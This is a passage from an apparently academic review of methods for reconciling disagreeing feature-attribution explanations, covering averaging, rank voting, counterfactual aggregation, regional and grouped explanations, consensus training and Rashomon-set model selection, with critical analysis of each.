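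The researchers tested the methods by combining 12 explanations of a ResNet-18 network's predictions on photographs. Averaging worked best overall when they standardised the explanations by the mean or only divided them by the standard deviation, but in every category of quality score, at least one single explainer beat all the combinations. Because the best explainer differed between categories, the researchers recommend combining, which performed satisfactorily in all of them.

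The experiments also included an older method, SupervisedXAI, which trains a regression to predict the outline of the object in a photograph from several explanations. Its maps concentrated on the center of the image. It is a poor choice for finding shortcuts, because its training rewards maps that mark the object even if the classifier relied on the background.

### When averaging lowers the error

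Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, justify averaging with a short proof. They assume that a true explanation Ê exists and measure an explainer's error as its squared distance from Ê. For J explanations E₁ to E_J with average Ē,

(1/J) Σ ‖Eⱼ − Ê‖² = ‖Ē − Ê‖² + (1/J) Σ ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖².

The left side is the explainers' typical error. The right side is the error of the average explanation plus the spread of the explanations around it. The spread can't be negative, so the average explanation is at least as accurate as the typical explainer, and more accurate unless all the explanations are identical.

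Suppose the true score for income is 0.30 and two explainers give 0.20 and 0.36. Their squared errors are 0.0100 and 0.0036, and the average of their scores, 0.28, has a squared error of 0.0004. If the explainers give 0.36 and 0.50 instead, the average is 0.43 and its squared error is 0.0169. That is less than the explainers' average squared error of 0.0218, but almost five times the squared error of the better explainer.

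Averaging therefore helps most when the errors point in different directions and no explainer is much better than the rest. If two explainers have uncorrelated errors that average zero, their average has a lower expected squared error than the better explainer only if the worse explainer's expected squared error is less than three times the better one's. If J explainers each have expected squared error s, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average has an expected squared error of s(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). With five explainers, this is 0.2s if ρ = 0 and 0.84s if ρ = 0.8.

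Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) prove a similar bound in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, but they overstate it when they write that aggregation does better than "one explanation function alone". The bound only supports a comparison with the typical explainer. They also state that a weighted average is no more sensitive to small input changes than its least sensitive member. This fails when one member returns the same scores for every applicant, because that member has zero sensitivity and mixing it with an explainer whose scores vary can only raise that.

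Their more useful finding is that different ways of combining explanations minimise different distances. The mean minimises the total squared distance to the individual explanations, and the median minimises the total absolute distance. If three explainers give postcode scores of 0, 0 and 0.6, the mean is 0.2 and the median is 0, so the 0.6 has no effect on the median.

Bhatt and colleagues also note that averaging can make explanations harder to read. If one explainer gives two features the scores (−1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), each explanation credits only one feature. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), splits the credit equally between the two. The researchers propose two search procedures that look for a simpler explanation between the originals. On an image of a handwritten 4, one procedure found an explanation with a complexity score of 3.21, compared with 3.69 for the simplest of the originals.

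In their main experiment, Rieger and Hansen removed segments of photographs in the order each explanation ranked them and measured how quickly the network's output fell. The average of five gradient-based explainers beat each individual explainer on four of five networks and tied with guided backpropagation on the fifth. The largest gain was on ResNet101, where the average scored 81.1 and the best individual explainer scored 77.8. On small images of digits and clothing, averaging did only about as well as the best individual methods.

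Rieger and Hansen also tested a version that gives a feature less weight when the explainers disagree about it. It divides each feature's average score by σ + ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the explainers' scores for that feature and ε is a constant that prevents division by very small numbers. Suppose three explainers all give income 0.2, but give postcode 0, 0 and 0.6, so both features average 0.2. With ε = 0.1, income gets 2.0 and postcode gets 0.52, so a shortcut that only one explainer found scores much lower than income. Rieger and Hansen set ε to ten times the average σ, which makes the penalty mild, and their two versions scored within 0.5 points of each other on every network.

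### Choosing weights to optimise a criterion

The true explanation is unknown, so Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) use measurable criteria instead in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. One criterion is infidelity. They make a random change I to the input and use the attribution scores φ to predict how the output will change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted change and the actual change Δf, E[(Iᵀφ − Δf)²], and lower is better.

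For k explanations stacked as the columns of a matrix Φ, they choose the weights ω that minimise

E[(IᵀΦω − Δf)²], with every ωᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ ωᵢ = 1.

A standard solver can find the best weights for each image. The weighted combination does at least as well on this criterion as the best single explainer, because the solver can put all the weight on one explainer. In practice, Decker and colleagues estimate the weights from m random changes, and the possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

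They tested this on ImageNet photographs with seven explainers, using 50 random changes to set the weights and 200 new ones to measure infidelity.

| Network | Best single explainer | Plain average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

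The optimised average did best on all five networks, while the plain average did worse than the best single explainer on each. Some advantage is to be expected, since the optimised weights were tuned for the same criterion used to compare the methods. But Decker and colleagues masked pixels by blurring them when they set the weights, and on ResNet-18 the optimised average still did best when they used zeros or the image's mean value instead.

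The best weights varied greatly between images, and for many explainers they covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. No fixed set of weights would have worked as well, so the method has to find new weights for each prediction. It also can't correct an error that all the explainers share. If they all give postcode a score of zero, every weighted average will too. Decker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend combining a diverse set of explainers.

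### AGREE

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, give more weight to explainers that agree with the others. They judge agreement by whether two explainers treat the same cases as similar, in four steps:

1. Each explainer scores the features of every case, and AGREE converts the scores to ranks.
2. For a pair of explainers A and B, AGREE finds the k cases whose explanations by A are most similar to A's explanation of the applicant. It then checks how close those cases are to the applicant according to B.
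3. It averages each explainer's agreement with the others to get a confidence for that explainer.
4. It averages the explainers' ranks, weighting each explainer by its confidence.

The agreement score in step 2 is

Σ (1 − D_A(i)) · align(i) / Σ (1 − D_A(i)),

where D_A(i) is neighbour i's distance from the applicant according to A. The term align(i) is 1 if neighbour i is as close as any case gets according to B, and 0 if it is as far away as any case gets. If two neighbours have A-distances of 0.1 and 0.3 and alignments of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4)/1.6 = 0.68. (In step 4, the paper's printed formula multiplies one explainer's ranks by everyone's confidence, so the weights cancel. The surrounding text describes a weighted average.)

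Pirie and colleagues combined feature rankings from LIME, two versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MAPLE, an explainer that uses a random forest to decide which training cases count as local. They used the combined ranks to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour predictor, reasoning that good importance scores should help it predict. For explanations of individual cases, AGREE matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, Spam, AGREE scored 0.86 and the plain average scored 0.87.

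AGREE did less well against an unweighted nearest-neighbour predictor, improving on it on only two datasets, tying on three and doing worse on three. The test also rewards features that predict the correct label, whether or not the explained model used them, so a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on a useless feature would do badly.

Weighting by agreement also gives the least influence to the dissenting explainer, which is a mistake if the others share a flaw. In 2025, Pirie replaced agreement with robustness, partly because agreement measured an explanation's quality only indirectly. The new version starts from the applicant and moves in small steps towards another real case in the same class, chosen for being near the boundary with the other class. At each step, it compares how much the applicant's data has changed with how much the explanation has changed. An explainer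 gets more weight if the two change together.

Pirie measured the infidelity of the combined explanations. The robustness-weighted average and the plain mean consistently did best, ahead of the median and the single most robust explanation. When the explainers were about equally robust, weighting made little difference. Pirie also applied AGREE to anomaly detection in an oil and gas dataset and reports that reducing disagreement can help detect false alerts, but gives no figures for this benefit.

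Weighting explainers by robustness has its own weakness, because an explainer can be stable simply because its output depends little on the model. In Decker and colleagues' tests, guided backpropagation was the most stable single explainer on three of four convolutional networks. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely changed when they randomised a network's upper layers. In *Understanding disagreement between humans and machines in XAI*, Pirie, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that detect pain in newborn babies and found that more robust explanations agreed more, while greater faithfulness could reduce agreement between pixels.

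### Voting on ranks

Voting avoids the problem of scale because it uses only each explainer's ranking of the features. In a Borda count with four features, each explainer gives 3 points to its top feature, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last.

| Feature | Rank from P | Rank from Q | Rank from R | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Debt | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
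| Tenure | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Postcode | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |

The combined order is income, debt, postcode, tenure. Another rule, Kemeny–Young, picks the order that reverses the fewest pairs across all the explainers' rankings. Two of the three explainers put tenure above postcode, so Kemeny–Young puts postcode last. The choice of rule determines whether postcode, the suspect feature, would appear among an applicant's top three reasons.

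Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine voting with quality weights. They score LIME, SHAP and Anchors on faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Anchors explains a prediction with a rule that nearly guarantees the same prediction whenever it holds. An explainer's weight is its distance from the worst values on these scores, divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and best values. Its vote for each feature is the squared inverse of the feature's rank, so a first place counts four times as much as a second.

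Their stated aim is only that the combined explanation should not come last on any measure. It met this aim in one set of tests on German credit data. Its average rank among the four explanations was 1.6 for simplicity, 2.4 for stability and 2.1 for faithfulness, whereas SHAP was first for stability and last for simplicity. On another credit dataset, PAKDD2010, the combined explanation tied for last on faithfulness, and it came last outright with a different weighting formula. These averages cover only ten cases per dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

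### When a vote beats the best explainer

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, presented at the neural networks conference ESANN, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) asked when a vote among explainers improves on the best single one. They used ten explainers, including the gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion. For each image, the explainers ranked 14-by-14-pixel patches, and a vote determined the top 20.

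The experiments compared Borda and Kemeny–Young with two other rules. Reciprocal rank fusion adds up scores that fall as a feature's rank gets lower, so high ranks count for much more than low ones. The Schulze method compares features in pairs and uses chains of majorities to settle cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The theory behind these rules assumes that every explainer's ranking π is a noisy copy of a correct ranking π*, with probability

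P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*)).

Here d is the distance between the rankings, and a larger γ means less noise. Rankings far from the correct one should be exponentially rarer than rankings close to it.

Nobody knows the correct ranking, so Xu and colleagues use the combined ranking in its place. They combine the rankings from the top n explainers and measure each ranking's distance from the combined one over many images. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares an observed distribution with a theoretical one, to check whether the distances fit the exponential pattern. The filtered vote uses the smallest n that passes this test.

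They then masked the chosen patches and measured the classifier's accuracy and how often its prediction changed. The paper defines both measures as changes caused by masking, but marks lower values as better. The figures make sense if they are the remaining accuracy and the share of unchanged predictions, so the table of results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet uses those labels.

| Method | Accuracy, all ten | Accuracy, filtered | Same prediction, all ten | Same prediction, filtered |
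|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.45 | – |

The best single explainer scored 0.34 on both measures, so voting with all ten explainers was worse than using the best one. Filtered voting was better than the best explainer on accuracy but still worse on unchanged predictions. When Xu and colleagues instead kept only the chosen patches and masked everything else, accuracy was 0.62 for the best single explainer and for every vote, filtered or not. But on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, all four filtered votes beat the best single explainer on both accuracy (0.48 to 0.49, against 0.52) and unchanged predictions (0.54 to 0.57, against 0.59).

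Xu and colleagues conclude that a vote succeeds when the explainers fit the noise model. Their results could also mean that filtering helps simply because it removes bad explainers. They don't explain how they rank explainers to find the top n. If they rank them by quality, dropping the worst few might have helped whether or not the rest passed the test. Combining equally good explainers that fail the test would be a useful control. Explainers that share an error could also pass, because the combination would contain the same error and their distances from the combination would be small.

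The theory also assumes that the explainers err independently. To test how much this matters, Xu and colleagues trained separate models on disjoint parts of the data and combined explanations of those models. They found no meaningful difference from the results for models trained on the same data, and infer that a lack of independence does little harm in practice. However, separate training makes only the models more independent. Any flaw in Integrated Gradients would be present on every model, and most of the ten explainers use gradients or something close to them, so they may share flaws.

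### Combining counterfactuals

Averaging is riskier for counterfactuals, because the average may not change the decision. Suppose the bank would approve the refused applicant with an income of £45,000, or with an income of £35,000 and £4,000 less debt. The average is an income of £40,000 and £2,000 less debt, which the bank may still refuse. The average is certain to be approved only if every point on the straight line between two approved applications is also approved, as it is for a linear classifier.

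Pirie proposes two ways to find what he calls a meta-counterfactual. EnsembleMCF collects counterfactuals from several explainers and ranks them by how close they are to the applicant's current situation, how few features they change, and how little they disagree with the others. GeneticMCF uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions, so it can find counterfactuals that none of the explainers produced.

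He compared EnsembleMCF and GeneticMCF with four ordinary explainers on five health and finance datasets, over 20 trials. EnsembleMCF agreed more with the other explainers and was no worse on closeness or the number of changes. GeneticMCF did better on those two measures but had trouble reducing disagreement.

One motive for this work is the abuse that Brughmans and colleagues described, in which a provider shows only the counterfactuals that suit it. A fixed rule for combining counterfactuals gives a bank less freedom to do this, though the bank still chooses which explainers to include. The rule may also hide the option most useful to the applicant. Someone who can't raise their income would rather hear about reducing their debt, even if most explainers give counterfactuals based on income.

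### Whether an average answers any question

The main objection to combining explanations is that explainers often measure different things, because they use different masking or interaction rules, so an average of their scores may measure none of those things. Rieger and Hansen's proof doesn't resolve this objection, because it holds for any choice of Ê. If an applicant wants to know exactly what marginal SHAP measures, then marginal SHAP's scores are the true explanation, and averaging them with any different scores adds error.

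Some averages have a meaning. In Herbinger and colleagues' example model, X₁ has a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 3. Their average, 1.5, is the Shapley value of X₁. The average always equals the Shapley value when interactions involve at most two features. With a three-way interaction worth 3, the average would still be 1.5 but the Shapley value would be 1.

Averaging the two versions of SHAP in the same example gives X₃ a score of 1.31 and X₄ a score of 1.69. Because Shapley values are linear, these are the exact scores for a hypothetical masking rule that averages the marginal and conditional outputs, though hardly any user would think to ask about that rule. Averaging a gradient with SHAP is even harder to interpret, because a gradient is a rate per unit of input and a SHAP value is an amount of output.

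One argument for averaging is that a combined explanation may still score better than any of its parts, as Decker and colleagues' did. This argument works for their method because it has a specific goal, which is to find the pixel scores that best predict how the output changes when pixels are blurred. The explainers only provide candidate scores. In principle, ordinary least squares could find the best scores without any explainers, but it would need far more than 50 trials for an image with thousands of pixels. The combination is best understood as a new explainer with its own definition. Someone with a different question has no reason to prefer it, and since faithfulness scores conflict, scoring best on one doesn't settle which explanation is best.

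The reply is weaker for plain averages and unfiltered votes, which did well in Rieger and Hansen's experiments but usually did worse than the best single explainer in the later ones. A plain average is still reasonable for a user who has no idea which explainer suits the model, since it protects against picking the worst. A user with a specific question is better off with an explainer that addresses it.

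### What averaging hides

In the Borda example, postcode got 3 points because one explainer ranked it first and two ranked it last. It would also have got 3 points if all three had ranked it third. The disagreement in the first case would give an auditor a reason to change the postcode and rerun the classifier, but the total doesn't show that disagreement.

An average can hide the structure of the model in the same way. X₁, with a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 3, averages 1.5, the same as a feature that adds exactly 1.5 and interacts with nothing. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* uses such differences instead of removing them. It explains FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog from three-dimensional weather data, by grouping the data in several ways. Each grouping tests the network differently, and comparing where the explanations agree and disagree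 gives information about the scale of the patterns it has learned.

Disagreement might also reveal tampering. Rieger and Hansen altered photographs slightly so that an explainer would return the map for a different image. Attacks on guided backpropagation carried over poorly to layer-wise relevance propagation, so the two maps of an altered photograph should differ more than usual. Averaging makes such attacks harder. Attacks on an average of three explainers raised the correlation with the false map by 0.54, compared with at least 0.74 for attacks on single explainers. But a user who saw only the average would not see the disagreement. Neither comparing nor averaging maps is likely to help against a dishonest bank, since Rieger and Hansen note that someone who can change the network's weights can mislead all the explainers at once.

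A bank can keep much of this information by printing each feature's lowest and highest scores beside the average. In the example with A and B, the average of 0.15 for region would appear with a range from 0.02 to 0.28. Without the range, a reader wouldn't know there was a disagreement to investigate.

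## Experiments in removing disagreement through regions, feature groups and training

Unlike averaging and voting, some methods try to remove the causes of a disagreement. They explain the model one region at a time, score interacting features together, or change the model itself.

### Splitting the input space into regions

Laberge and colleagues begin with a toy model of five features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The output is x₀ if x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise. They explain the model with partial dependence, SHAP and permutation feature importance (PFI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other cases. As they define them, these methods measure pure, partial and full effects, respectively. The methods disagree strongly about x₁, which only determines whether the output is x₀ or x₂. Its mean squared score, calculated from the formula, is 0 with partial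 dependence, 0.04 with SHAP and 0.17 with PFI.

If we look only at cases where x₁ is at least 0, the model is simply x₀ and the disagreement disappears. Laberge and colleagues' method, FD-Trees (short for functional decomposition trees), searches for such regions. It grows a decision tree whose leaves are regions where the model is as close to additive as possible, then explains each case using only the cases in its own region as reference data. One version measures the disagreement in a region Ω as

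R(Ω) = average over cases in Ω of Σᵢ (φ₁(i) − φ₂(i))²,

where φ₁ is PFI and φ₂ is partial dependence, and looks for the regions with the smallest total. Another version uses the average squared gap between the model's output and its additive part. Both are zero for an additive model. The number of possible partitions is infinite, so the tree makes one cut at a time and never revisits it. On the toy model it cut x₁ at 0.02, close to the true threshold of 0.

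Herbinger and colleagues generalise this in GRANITE, which can also reconcile explanations that use different masking rules. With its default settings, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each feature, run the model on every combination of one case's value for that feature with another case's values for the rest.
2. Treat the whole dataset as one region. Try up to 39 cut points on each feature and compute the disagreement on both sides of each cut.
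3. Make the cut that leaves the least disagreement, then repeat on each side. Stop when a region has fewer than 40 cases, its disagreement is below 0.05, or the tree has reached its maximum depth.
4. Work back up the tree and undo any cut that doesn't reduce disagreement by at least 0.05 for each region it adds.

In their example model, 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, splitting on X₂ removes the interaction between X₁ and X₂. In the region where X₂ = 1, the three credits given to X₁ = 1 therefore all become 3.

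### Results on real data

Laberge and colleagues fitted 540 FD-Trees to random forests and gradient-boosted trees on six datasets. Even random cuts reduced disagreement, because a case differs less from the average within a region, which shrinks both its scores and the differences between explainers. To control for this, they compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output. The regression trees produced the smallest scores by far, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement more than either.

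One of the datasets records hourly bicycle rentals in Washington. With the whole dataset as reference, PFI ranked "working day" second among the ten features, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree split first on that feature. Predictions peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and averaging over all days hides this difference.

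Herbinger and colleagues measured how much disagreement remained on the same data as they allowed deeper trees. They learned the regions on training data and measured disagreement on test data. The ranges cover gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. Disagreement without any cuts counts as 100%.

| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
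| Full and pure effects on the model's error | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Conditional and marginal masking, pure effects on predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and marginal masking, full effects on the model's error | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

These figures lack a comparison with random trees, so part of each drop may come from smaller explanations. Still, at most eight regions were enough to remove over 80% of every kind of disagreement.

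Regions work best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and holidays. Smooth interactions are harder to remove this way. If a model multiplies two independent features that are spread evenly between −1 and 1, halving the range of one feature reduces the squared disagreement to a quarter, but no number of splits brings it to zero. GRANITE can also remove only interactions that involve three or more features and keep those between pairs. With this setting, it split the bicycle data on "working day" and left the joint effect of hour and temperature for the user to read from a plot.

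### What a regional explanation leaves out

A regional explanation compares a case with others in its region instead of with the whole dataset. On Adult Income, a census dataset used to predict who earns over $50,000, every FD-Tree fitted to a random forest first separated husbands and wives from everyone else. SHAP and partial dependence then agreed much better about age and education. But a married person's scores then describe how they differ from other married people. If the model predicts higher incomes for married people in general, that difference appears in the region's average and not in anyone's scores.

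The same effect could hide a shortcut. Suppose a bank's classifier applies different rules in two groups of postcodes, and the tree splits the data between them. If the classifier uses postcode for nothing else, postcode will score zero in both regions and every explainer will agree. An auditor would have to read the tree as well as the scores to notice this. Laberge and colleagues admit that using regions is more work for users, who must understand each region and the model's behaviour in it, but they consider this work necessary. They recommend that people who prefer to keep the whole dataset as reference show all three explainers side by side, so that any disagreement reveals the interactions.

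Regions also make the remaining disagreement easier to interpret. When the model is additive in a region, and SHAP, partial dependence and PFI all use the same reference data and output, the three should agree there. If a SHAP program still disagrees with the other two, the cause is probably its approximation or its code. This is a fair test of SHAP because the tree's objective used only the other two explainers.

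### Merging features that interact

Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, keep the whole input space but group features that interact and give each group one joint score. In Herbinger and colleagues' model, when X₁ and X₂ both equal 1, their group scores 3 under every interaction rule because neither feature interacts with any feature outside the group.

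Laberge and Ahmad prove that interactions between groups cause disagreement among faithfulness metrics as well as among explainers. Without such interactions, a single explanation is optimal by all the faithfulness metrics they consider. If the groups' effects add up, masking any selection of groups changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores, so the error measured by a metric such as infidelity is zero whichever groups the metric masks and however it weights them.

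Their algorithm, AGREED, looks for a grouping that comes close to this. According to an online summary of *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, the algorithm starts with single features or small image patches and computes the squared gap between each group's full and pure effects. It then takes the group with the largest gap and merges it with the group it interacts with most. It repeats this until the total gap falls below a threshold or the user's chosen number of groups remains. In images, only neighbouring patches can merge, and the algorithm finds a new grouping for each image.

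On synthetic data, AGREED recovered the true groups, and so did two of the methods it was compared with. On a marketing dataset, merging reduced the disagreement between explainers, even for pairs of explainers that the algorithm did not optimise, and the faithfulness errors moved towards zero together. The benefit was clearer for a model with mostly pairwise interactions than for boosted trees with more complicated interactions. In tests on photographs with three networks, AGREED's patches gave less disagreement and lower infidelity than a fixed grid or ordinary superpixels of the same average size.

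Grouping features makes the explanation coarser. In the extreme case, all the features form one group, whose score is the prediction minus the average. Every explainer and metric then agrees, but the user learns nothing about individual features. A bank might instead find income and postcode in one group with a score of −0.20. That score doesn't show whether the classifier would have treated the applicant differently at another address, though the grouping does suggest that income and postcode interact. Laberge and Ahmad ask in their slides, "How do we interpret the contribution of a group???"

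Merging features that interact also doesn't resolve disagreements about correlated features. X₃ and X₄ don't interact in Herbinger and colleagues' model, so AGREED would not merge them, and marginal and conditional SHAP would still rank them in opposite orders.

### Training a model for agreement

Regions and groups leave the model as it is. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues instead train a neural network so that its explainers agree, an approach known as consensus training. Their method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), minimises

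L = (1 − λ) ℓ_task − λ [μ s(E₁, E₂) + (1 − μ) p(E₁, E₂)].

Here ℓ_task is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, E₁ and E₂ are two explanations of the same prediction, s is their Spearman correlation and p is their Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves. The weight λ sets how much agreement matters relative to accuracy, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the correlations, which would reward disagreement. The minus sign matches its stated aim.)

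Training uses derivatives to adjust the network, so both explainers must be differentiable. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation. If the average gradient along the path that Integrated Gradients follows matches the gradient at the input, the model is probably closer to linear.

They trained networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California Housing, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on unseen cases with λ = 0.5. The loss included only those two explainers, but agreement between others also rose. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it went from 56%, barely above the chance level of 50%, to 79%.

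Agreement usually cost some accuracy. The table gives test accuracy with μ = 0.75, the setting used in most of the experiments.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Network, λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

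Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats logistic regression, because otherwise one might as well use the simpler model. All the networks in the table meet this standard, but some lost much more of their lead over logistic regression than others. At λ = 0.5, the network lost almost none of its lead on Bank Marketing, about 15% of it on Electricity, and half of it on California Housing. With the Pearson correlation alone and the same λ, accuracy on California Housing was 80.3%, below logistic regression.

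### The test with junk features

A network could satisfy the agreement term by making every explainer return the same uninformative scores. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random "junk" features until they made up half the features, then counted how often at least one appeared in an explainer's top five. A random ranking would include one about 99% of the time. Each cell gives the percentage for ordinary training, then for consensus training with λ = 0.5.

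| Explainer | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient times input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

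They conclude that consensus training does not corrupt the explanations. That conclusion is fair for Bank Marketing and Electricity, where no figure rose and most fell. But on California Housing, five of the six figures rose, and SHAP's more than doubled.

An explainer can be right to rank a junk feature in the top five. The network may have learned to use the junk feature by overfitting, or it may use some of the real features so little that a junk feature takes fifth place by a small margin. The test rules out explanations that have become pure noise. It provides little evidence about whether the explainers divide the credit correctly among the real features, and none about shortcuts, which would count as real features here.

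### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers can also look for a model that already has the explanation they want. Many models often perform about equally well on the same data, and researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. Li, Deng and Barnard (*EXAGREE*, 2024) define it as all models whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the best model. They search this set for a model whose feature ranking matches one supplied by a stakeholder, such as a doctor or a loan officer.

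The algorithm first samples models from around a trained reference model and describes each by a mask, a set of numbers that specifies how the model differs from the reference. It then trains a second network to predict feature attributions from masks. Next, it adjusts the masks to raise the Spearman correlation between the predicted feature ranking and the stakeholder's, using a smooth approximation of sorting so that it can use gradients. It optimizes several candidates at once, then computes the actual attributions of the models it finds, in case the second network predicted them badly. Li and colleagues point out that the set may contain no model with the requested ranking.

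One test on Adult Income started from a logistic regression model and compared explanations with a ranking treated as ground truth. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the original model and 0.93 for the selected model, and the share of top features with the correct rank rose from 0 to 0.25. But the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients already had a correlation of 1.00 on the original model, so a user could have fixed most of the problem by changing the explainer. A revised version of the paper, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), adds a single score that combines faithfulness with plausibility to the stakeholder. On six real datasets, *EXAGREE* reports gains in faithfulness, plausibility and fairness without a loss of accuracy.

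Choosing a different model can be a real improvement. If two classifiers are equally accurate and only one relies on postcode, the bank should prefer the one that doesn't. The choice can also affect disagreement. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found that the pairs of explainers that disagreed most varied considerably between equally accurate models.

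Li and colleagues' measure of success is risky because it assumes that a ranking closer to the target is more faithful, when a stakeholder's ranking reflects what the stakeholder expects, not what the model does. A search over many models may find one that truly relies most on income, or one for which the explainer misses the role of postcode, and both would get the same score.

### Whether trained agreement is still evidence

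The main objection to consensus training is that agreement between explainers loses its value as evidence about the model once developers optimise for it, an instance of Goodhart's law. Suppose explainers agree closely on 80% of sound classifiers and 40% of unsound ones. Seeing close agreement then doubles the odds that a classifier is sound. If consensus training raises both figures to 95%, seeing close agreement no longer changes those odds.

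Agreement can be informative when nobody has optimised for it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that when equally accurate models agreed more with one another, their explanations tended to match the process that generated the data more closely. Nobody had selected these models for agreement, and the correlation may not hold for models that are selected that way. The same caution applies to agreement between explainers, although the finding concerned agreement between models.

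One defence of consensus training is that it makes the model simpler and therefore easier to explain. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested part of this by taking flat slices through the input space and measuring how well a linear function fitted the network's output on each slice. On the Electricity dataset, the fit improved as λ increased, so consensus training did make the network more linear. An explanation of one prediction should then hold for a wider range of similar cases, which is a benefit whether or not anybody treats the explainers' agreement as evidence.

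Consensus training must have changed something besides linearity. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Linearity increased by a similar amount in these networks, but their explainers agreed hardly any better. One possible reason, based on Han and colleagues' theory, is that explainers can rank features differently even on a perfectly linear model. The experiments don't identify what else consensus training changed.

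Even if the reply is right, it concerns only how easily people can explain the model, and a perfectly linear classifier can still be unsound. Consensus training might even push the network towards a shortcut such as postcode. Suppose income matters only up to £40,000, while the postcode score has a linear effect. For an applicant on £50,000, the gradient for income is zero but the average gradient along the path is not, so the loss can penalise the use of income. For postcode the two gradients are equal, so its use does not incur this penalty. If the two features predict repayment about equally well, training could shift the network from income to postcode.

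The objection applies less to splitting and merging because they do not change the classifier, so they cannot make it any more or less sound. Agreement within a region shows that the model is close to additive there, which users can check on new cases. It is not evidence that the features are proper. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes more agreement is better, although other researchers have used disagreement to detect irregularities in models and data.

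A bank that uses consensus training can still test its classifier on measures that the training did not optimise. For example, it can change the postcode on real applications and count how many decisions change, both for the consensus-trained network and for an ordinary network trained on the same data. If more of the consensus-trained network's decisions change, its explainers may agree better because the network relies more on postcode.

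## Studies of practitioners facing conflicting explanations

People who face conflicting explanations at work may not use regions, feature groups or consensus training, which all come from research papers. Krishna and colleagues studied what these people do, first through interviews and then through a survey.

### Interviews at three companies

The six measures of agreement came from these half-hour interviews. All 25 data scientists used explainers such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found disagreements between them. They typically looked at the top five to ten features instead of comparing raw scores.

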